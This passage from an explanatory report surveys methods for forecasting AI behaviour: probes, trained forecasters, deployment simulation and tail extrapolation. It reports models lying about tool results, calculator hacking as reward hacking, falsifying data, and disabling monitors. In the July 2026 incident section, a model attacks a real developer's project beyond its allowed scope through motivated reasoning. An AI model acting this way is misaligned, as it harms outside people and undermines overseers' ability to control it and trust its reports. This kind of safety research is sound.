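where *a* is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, taken from a layer just past the middle of the model, and *σ* is again the logistic function. The researchers ran the model on many prompts, recorded *a* and what the model went on to do, and chose *w* and *c* to fit. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough. To apply this to the office assistant, a developer would collect past requests, label each resulting report according to whether it hid an error, and fit the probe to the activations from just before the assistant began writing.

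Some prompts don't determine the behaviour, so a probe also needs a rule for when to make no forecast. Ashok and May base theirs on conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how much confidence to require. In its standard form, one sets aside *n* cases that played no part in fitting the probe. For each, one computes

*s*ᵢ = 1 − *p̂*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ),

where *p̂*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the probe gave to what the model actually did. A large *s*ᵢ means a bad forecast. With 99 cases and an allowed error of 10%, one takes the 90th smallest of these scores as a limit. For a new prompt, one keeps every behaviour whose score would be within the limit. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the order of all 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true behaviour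 is among those kept.

This guarantee holds even if the probe is poor, but a poor probe will keep either several behaviours or none in most cases, and so give no definite forecast. The guarantee also requires the new cases to resemble the old ones. If the company fitted a probe to sales reports and then used it on disciplinary letters, the 90% guarantee would no longer hold.

In their experiments, Ashok and May used a related but simpler rule. The probe makes a forecast only when its highest probability exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold as low as possible while keeping at least 90% of these forecasts correct on the cases set aside. They describe the resulting error bounds as provable, but the standard argument bounds the error rate over all new cases, not the error rate among those in which the probe makes a forecast. Choosing the lowest threshold that meets the 90% target also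 tends to make the probe slightly more accurate on the cases set aside than on new ones. In one test, accuracy fell to 84%.

How often the probe was confident enough to make a forecast varied greatly.

| Behaviour to predict | Share of prompts with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% |
| Declining to answer an unanswerable question (two datasets) | 44% and 15% |
| Which option the model will choose after reasoning | 37% on average |
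| Breaking a required data format (three datasets) | Over 8% on two, none on the third |
| Giving an answer with low confidence | About 4% |

A later abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking (tricking a model into complying with a harmful request) by 91%. The probes performed better on larger models but could not predict whether an answer would be correct, which depends on facts the model may not have.

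Another model could probably recognise many malicious requests by reading them, so the probe's high coverage of these requests may not depend on information that only the activations hold. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raises a similar problem for probes that predict which of 10,000 tasks a model prefers. If a model tends to prefer mathematics, a probe could succeed by detecting that a task is mathematical. The paper proposes changing the context so that the model's preferences change, then checking whether the probe's predictions change with them.

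Timing is another difficulty with agents. When the office assistant receives its manager's request, it has not yet opened the ledger, so its activations can't reflect an invoice it hasn't seen. A developer would have to keep running the probe as the assistant worked and hope that it gave a warning before the assistant left out the error. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows that a probe can detect most failures and still warn too late. It tested probes for loops, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. On Apertus and Llama models, the alarm came before most loops began. On a Mistral model, the probes caught 99% of the failures, but usually only after the loop had started.

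### Training a copy to forecast

A probe leaves the target model unchanged and learns only how to read it. Levy and colleagues go further and train a whole copy of the model as what they call a Behavior Forecaster. The copy reads one complete run of the target model, including its prompt, written reasoning and answer, and produces a number instead of text. (In Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, a single model learns both to act and to forecast its next actions, but the purpose is cheaper training.)

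The researchers trained forecasters for two targets. The first is the chance that the model would repeat its answer if run again on the same prompt. The second is how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt, such as a sentence in a mathematics problem. They got the labels by running the target model, without human labeling. For the first target, they ran each prompt ten times. If seven runs gave the same answer, each of those seven got the label 6/9, because six of the nine other runs agreed with it. For the second, they removed one part of the prompt and ran the shortened version ten times. If an answer appeared in all ten original runs but only four of the shortened ones, the label for that part was 0.6.

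A prompt with eight removable parts therefore requires 90 runs, but only during training. Once trained, the forecaster takes one run as input and produces its estimate in a single step, using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that a frontier model needs to read and assess the same run.

Levy and colleagues compared the trained copies with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which forecast the same quantities from the same runs. The table shows the rank correlations between the forecasts and the measured values for Qwen3.5-2B, a small reasoning model.

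| Forecaster | Repeating the answer | Sensitivity to removed input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the target | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Simple internal signal | 0.206 | 0.016 |

The simple signals were the probability the target assigned to its final answer and its attention to each part of the prompt as it wrote that answer. The trained copy's lead is largest in predicting whether the target would repeat its answer. A reader can often tell which facts an argument uses, but apparently not whether the model would reach the same conclusion again. The model's written reasoning can sound equally sure whether or not it would.

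The copy had an advantage in this comparison because it had been trained on many labelled runs of the target, and the frontier models had not. On a new kind of problem, the forecaster could lose much of its lead. One forecaster for the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think was trained on factual claims and mathematics, and it predicted repetition on logic puzzles with a correlation of only 0.005. After up to 600 steps of further training on such puzzles, the correlation rose to 0.438. On another new task, predicting whether an answer depended on a hint from the user, the best trained forecaster scored 0.800 after some adaptation, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.768 without any.

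To find out what made the method work, the researchers changed one part of it at a time, again with OLMo as the target.

| Version of the forecaster | Repeating the answer | Sensitivity to removed input |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Without the written reasoning | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Same design, random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| OLMo's weights fixed, only the output stage trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

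For both targets, starting from the target's own weights worked better than starting from random weights. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the copy's internal representations already suiting the kind of reasoning the target writes, leaving less to learn in training. But a network with random weights has learned no language, so the comparison shows only that starting from a trained model helps, not that the model has to be the target. A different model of the same size might have done nearly as well, as Song and colleagues' argument about similarity would suggest.

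The written reasoning helped a great deal in predicting repetition but hardly at all in predicting sensitivity, where the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714 without it. The prompt and the answer evidently contained most of the information the forecaster needed to predict sensitivity.

When the researchers prompted OLMo to read its own runs and forecast in words, it did much worse than the trained copy and worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The version with fixed weights, which used OLMo's unchanged activations, still predicted repetition with a correlation of 0.475. A model's activations can therefore contain information about what it will do that is missing from its answers when it is prompted for a forecast. Ashok and May's probes could sometimes predict the outcome before the model had written anything, which also suggests that activations contain such information.

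A forecaster could also learn much of this information from the text of many runs, since the network with random starting weights predicted repetition just as well as the one that used OLMo's activations. A company that rents its office assistant and can't see the activations could therefore run the assistant repeatedly on old requests, label the reports and train its own forecaster. The evidence so far comes from target models with 2 and 7 billion weights that solved mathematics and logic problems or checked facts, and hiding something would not have helped with any of those tasks.

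## Can tests before release predict behaviour after release?

A company with a record of old requests can give them to the new version of its assistant instead of using them to train a forecaster. It can then count how often the assistant's reports hide an error and expect roughly the same rate once staff start using it. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations and calls it deployment simulation, where deployment means releasing a model for real use. Williams and colleagues compare the method's forecasts for three models with how those models behaved after release.

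Developers have more often relied on hard test prompts, such as real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. These are useful for comparing how models handle difficult cases, but models fail on them far more often than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave an unsafe answer to 21% of OpenAI's hard prompts about harassment, while graders flagged harassment in about 0.06% of its replies to ordinary users.

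### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind of misbehaviour, and record the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
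5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If *r*(new → old) is the rate when the new model answers conversations taken from the old model's users, and *r*(new) is its rate after release, the forecast is

*r*(new) ≈ *r*(new → old).

The method relies on the simulated setting resembling the real product and on people continuing to ask for similar things. It also simulates only one reply at a time, following a conversation with the old model, so it can't capture how users adapt to the new one. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Real conversations also look less like tests, and a model may behave differently when its input resembles one.

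Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main study doesn't cover uses such as an office assistant that reads a ledger.

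Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour involve unacceptable content, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine include lying about a tool's results, claiming to have finished a task, and asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the work. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but reconstructed those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

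### How close were the forecasts?

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
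| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Across all 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5.

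Both figures are less impressive than they look. A forecast can get a high correlation just by ranking common misbehaviours above rare ones, because some are over a hundred times as common as others and these differences largely persist from one version to the next. In the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5.

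This agrees with the formal test, in which the simulation did not beat the previous model's rates (*p* = 0.66). That result depended mostly on the common behaviours. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts offset its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Williams and colleagues also scored the forecasts they had filed before the release and the revised ones as originally registered. Neither set was significantly better than the previous rates (*p* = 0.64 and 0.20).

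The simulation did better against a baseline forecast made from the hard test prompts. The researchers made this forecast by fitting a line relating each earlier model's failures on the prompts to its rate in real use. The simulation beat the baseline for six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

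### Predicting the direction of change

A release team may care less about exactly how often a problem occurs than about whether it will get worse. The team can simulate the old and new models on the same conversations and compare the two rates, so that any error affecting both equally cancels out.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with hard prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of content in each of three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. The simulation was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall from 56 to 38 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

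Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six that the hard prompts missed concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed a hard prompt on that subject, so the prompts gave no prediction, which the researchers counted as wrong. The real changes in extremist content were also based on very few conversations, since a rate of 2 in 100,000 is about four in a sample of 200,000. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, both methods did little better than chance, with the simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

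The simulation also improved most on the previous model's rates where the changes were large. Its estimate was closer than the previous rate to the actual rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in GPT-5.4, but for only 3 of the other 9. Dividing the cases this way almost guarantees a contrast, because the previous rate is by definition off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in which group.

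### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic and passes it off as a web search. OpenAI calls this a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release, and their automated audit found the behaviour, so the method would have revealed it before the real release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

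The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. A team that relied on this forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when the problem had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran a third simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its own users. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two parts:

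*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first part compares old and new conversations in the same simulated setting, so it measures the effect of changes in what users ask. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how unrealistic the setting is. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the third simulation gives 20, and the real rate is 40. Each source of error then makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, for a combined factor of 4. If the real rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match it.

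For GPT-5.4, the unrealistic setting caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without that setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product. They say they have since fixed this, but the published forecasts predate the fix.

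A developer can measure this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations, but using that measurement to correct the forecast does not always help. GPT-5.2's simulated rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000, and its real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion, from 36.5 to 54.4, would have brought it much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For sexual content, however, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the real rate of 110. Making the simulation more realistic would probably work better than adjusting its results.

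Changes in what users ask may be harder to deal with. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product, such as new system prompts. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might give better forecasts. Recent conversations still wouldn't contain requests people make only because the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

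### Forecasts by outsiders

Regulators and independent researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in real use.

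The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 also showed up in the WildChat tests at about the right rate, although the original conversations could not have contained anything like it. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

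An outsider could therefore use old public conversations to estimate roughly how common a failure is in ordinary chat. But for six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or finished work, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble an agent's work.

### What can a clean test rule out?

Suppose the company replays 200,000 old requests and the new assistant never hides an error. If the true rate is *r* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

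(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the assistant hides no errors in 200,000 test runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it hides them is 1.5 in 100,000. The company can be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher, but if it's that high and staff make 10 million requests, the assistant will hide an error in about 150 reports.

The smoothed estimate that Williams and colleagues use would put the rate at about 0.25 in 100,000, a sixth of the bound. The two numbers differ because the estimate is a forecast, while the bound is the highest rate that is still plausible given the test results. The bound is usually more important for a severe failure.

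The bound also depends on conditions that real tests may not meet. Many runs of nearly identical requests provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 3 in 100,000. The bound applies only to the kind of request in the sample, however large the sample is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, of whether GPT-6 Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained that inaccurate data would cause harm. The explanation almost certainly made a difference, but the true rate with the explanation could still be as high as 1.5 in 10,000.

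Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than estimating the rate of a known one, because a single odd reply may not attract attention. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, which is a strong assumption, especially for misbehaviour designed to look innocent. They also wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types, so each type needed at least a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. This requires an expected count of about 20, so the lowest rate they could reliably detect was 20/*n* instead of 3/*n*, or about 3 in 100,000. They found no new type in GPT-5.4 above that rate.

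OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure could be much rarer and still matter. If it happened once in 10 million conversations, a service that handled a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million would take 30 million simulated conversations without a failure.

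The company can measure rarer behaviour by testing more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 comes from a manager who wants the figures left alone. The company could replay 100,000 requests of this kind. If the assistant hid an error in ten of them, the rate would be 1 in 10,000 within the group, which adds 1 in 10 million to the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for severe failures. But the company has to know which requests are risky, and for all the others the limit is still 3/*n*.

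### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Another way is to get more information from each query than whether it led to a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, begin with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query will produce a given behaviour:

*p*(*x*) = P(the output shows the behaviour | query *x*).

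A model might refuse a query 999 times out of 1,000 and give dangerous instructions once. A test that runs the query once will probably record a refusal, even though the query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the dangerous instructions) is 0.001. A developer can compare these probabilities across queries and see how steeply they rise towards the riskiest ones, before any query has caused a failure.

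Small probabilities can also add up. If *n* queries each run once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

To forecast the worst queries, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, in which the tail thins at a steady rate. Each time the score rises by a fixed amount, the share of queries above it falls by the same factor. If *S*(*ψ*) is that share,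 then for high scores

ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*,

where *a* is negative. The score that only 1 query in *n* exceeds has *S* = 1/*n*, so

*ψ*ₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−*ψ*ₙ)).

This makes −ln *p*ₙ a power law in *n*, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p*ₙ by the same constant. The researchers chose this pattern partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, and then checked it against data. The theory doesn't prove that language models must follow it.

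Suppose the company writes 1,000 versions of the request for a sales report and estimates, for each, the chance that the assistant will hide an error. The highest probability is 0.001 and the tenth highest is 0.0001, so 1 request in 1,000 reaches 0.001 and 1 in 100 reaches 0.0001. If *p* is the highest probability expected in a set of requests, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, when the number of requests rises tenfold from 100 to 1,000. The last three rows of this table continue the pattern.

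| Riskiest request among | −ln *p* | Chance of hiding an error | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A forecast like this is sensitive to the few values it is based on. If the highest measured probability had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been 5.9% instead of 2.1%. Jones and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting their line to the ten highest scores, but ten is still a small number.

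### How well does the extrapolation work?

The researchers first tested whether Claude models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw the information out. Running every query thousands of times would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, which requires no repeated sampling.

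Researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. That rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of 10 must have been off by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

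The tail method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed a given level of risk, the tail method was typically off by a factor of about 6 and the bell curve by several thousand, so ordinary queries are evidently of little use for predicting the most dangerous ones.

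A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each reply contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Forecasts for the worst query were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual value. In cases where no test query reached a 50% chance of eliciting the information but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

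They also tested whether any of up to 90,000 system prompts would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer in a two-option quiz. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. Where no tested prompt had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively.

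Most of these tests extrapolate by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend holds that far. The method also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries. That assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next request, or when a customer uses the model for something new. Testers must also choose a specific behaviour to look for, so the method can't reveal an unknown one.

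### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result can depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls.

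They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. To make the results realistic, they gave the simulating model four kinds of help: the original conversation with its tool results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then saw one real and one simulated version of the end of each task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

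Even a convincing simulation can give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator that made tools work too reliably would make an agent look safer than it is. The original conversation helps the simulator reproduce such failures, but only as long as the new model acts similarly to the old one. Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a better test of a simulator than judging how convincing it looks. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex tasks, its simulated rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

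OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but with so few cases, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70% of Sol's. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

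The judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but not perfect. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about relative risk within the company, because outside customers use the agent differently.

The monitor flagged no actions by either model in the most severe category, which covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan. With 54,218 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is about 5.5 in 100,000. At that rate, there would be about 55 such actions if staff gave Astra a million similar tasks. The bound assumes that the monitor would recognise a plan and that the plan would be visible in the final turn of a task.

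## Why do forecasts of model behaviour fail?

The bound on GPT-6 Astra's most severe misbehaviour covers only tasks like those in OpenAI's sample. Some of the worst forecasting failures come from situations that no sample contained. One such situation arose in July 2026, when researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, were measuring how well models could attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Two of the models acted against real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise.

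In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve its exercise by permitted means. It then tried to compromise a real developer's software project, describing the developer as part of the simulation. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

Researchers ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

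The institute probably did not expect this, because it routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests and has since stopped. Past records would have given little warning. After similar incidents in its own testing, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, a misconfigured test had connected the model to the internet. A forecast based on the rate in those transcripts would have been almost zero for Mythos 5 at AISI, because hardly any of them can have resembled AISI's test.

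### What happened on the reruns

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the worst case for AISI. The researchers returned the model to the point just before its main attack and let it continue, with another model simulating the results of its actions. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary, so the researchers edited the summary to change the information Mythos 5 had. They added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test.

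Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when given all 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 when the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack. But when they questioned it instead of letting it continue, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. A forecaster who relied on those answers would have confidently made the wrong prediction about what the model would do.

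The researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the developer, all of which supported the view that the developer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but they had no details of the training and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also names motivated reasoning, along with a willingness to take harmful actions and weak operational security.

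The institute's researchers wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models on each several times to find out whether the incident was a freak event. The table shows how often each model attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the last step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
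| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The behaviour was therefore common enough to forecast, if someone had written the scenarios before July. The previous version's rate was hard to beat as a forecast in OpenAI's study of ordinary chat, but it would have been a poor one here, because the rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three successive OpenAI models and fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

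### Small changes in wording and setting

A model responds to the exact text it is given, and a forecaster usually knows only roughly what that text will be. Renaming a tool changed how often o4-mini used it in *PropensityBench*, and renaming two variables in a program almost eliminated one of Gemma's mistakes. It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. In the reruns, sixteen facts that should have stopped Mythos 5 made no difference to whether it attacked, while one direct instruction cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%.

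A model's behaviour can depend heavily on where a scenario begins. GPT-5.5 never attempted the last step in 500 runs of the new scenarios, so a forecaster might have thought it safe, but it frequently continued the attack in the reconstruction of the July incident. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the reconstruction began with an attack already under way and counted preparation as well as completed attempts. But the difference makes sense given the model's stated reasons. It mostly held back in the new scenarios because of practical obstacles, and Mythos 5 had already overcome many of these in the reconstruction, so GPT-5.5's earlier rate of zero was weak evidence of what it would do once they were gone.

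Mistakes in the setting can matter as much as deliberate changes. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for some of AISI's original exercises mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. A forecaster who knew only the intended design of the exercise would not have known that the model would face this conflict.

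The wording of a question also affects the measurements that forecasters use. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of seven models often said that it would and then attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the developer was real, the contradiction was clear in just three. A company might therefore learn something different by asking its office assistant "Would leaving out this invoice mislead the board?" than by asking "Is this invoice a duplicate?", even though the assistant would write the same report either way.

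### Errors add up over long tasks

Suppose a forecaster predicts each step of a task correctly with probability *q*, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting all *n* steps right is

P(all correct) = *q*ⁿ.

A forecaster with 99% accuracy per step predicts an entire 50-step task correctly about 60% of the time. Full-length runs in AISI's new scenarios typically took between 146 and 196 turns, depending on the model. With the same accuracy per turn, a forecast of the whole run would be right only 14–23% of the time.

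Most forecasts don't need to get every step right. A forecast that the office assistant will report the duplicate invoice may still be correct even if the assistant unexpectedly opens the ledger before the e-mail. In such cases the formula is too pessimistic, but it can also be too optimistic, because one unexpected step may change everything that follows.

One way this happens is through the summaries that models write during long tasks. In the July incident, Mythos 5's summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and parts of its surroundings. When the model continued from the summary, it no longer had the full record behind those conclusions. As the task went on in the reruns, Mythos 5 also said more often that the developer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. XenoSpectrum describes a related pattern, in which models that recognised the harm early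 attacked less, but those that had begun an attack almost never stopped.

When a model rarely turns back, small errors in the forecast for each step become large errors in the forecast for the task. If the chance of starting to misbehave is *h* at each step, the chance that it starts at some point in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

Suppose the office assistant takes 150 steps to close the quarterly accounts, and at each step has a 0.5% chance of deciding that discrepancies are not worth mentioning. If it never reconsiders, it will reach that decision in 53% of runs. A forecaster who estimated the chance at 0.25% per step would have predicted 31%, and that error in the per-step estimate is far too small to notice in a short test.

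Forecasts are worse for agents. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact test items, the models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation with the measured rates of about 0.31 on the five single-turn tests and about 0.14 on the four agent tests. The length of the agent tests may not be the only reason, since models also differ more from one another on some of them.

### When the model recognises a test

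Most forecasts assume that a model will behave after release as it did under test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, can break this link. Let *t* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *r*₂ its rate when it believes the situation is real. The measured rate is then

*m* = *t r*₁ + (1 − *t*) *r*₂.

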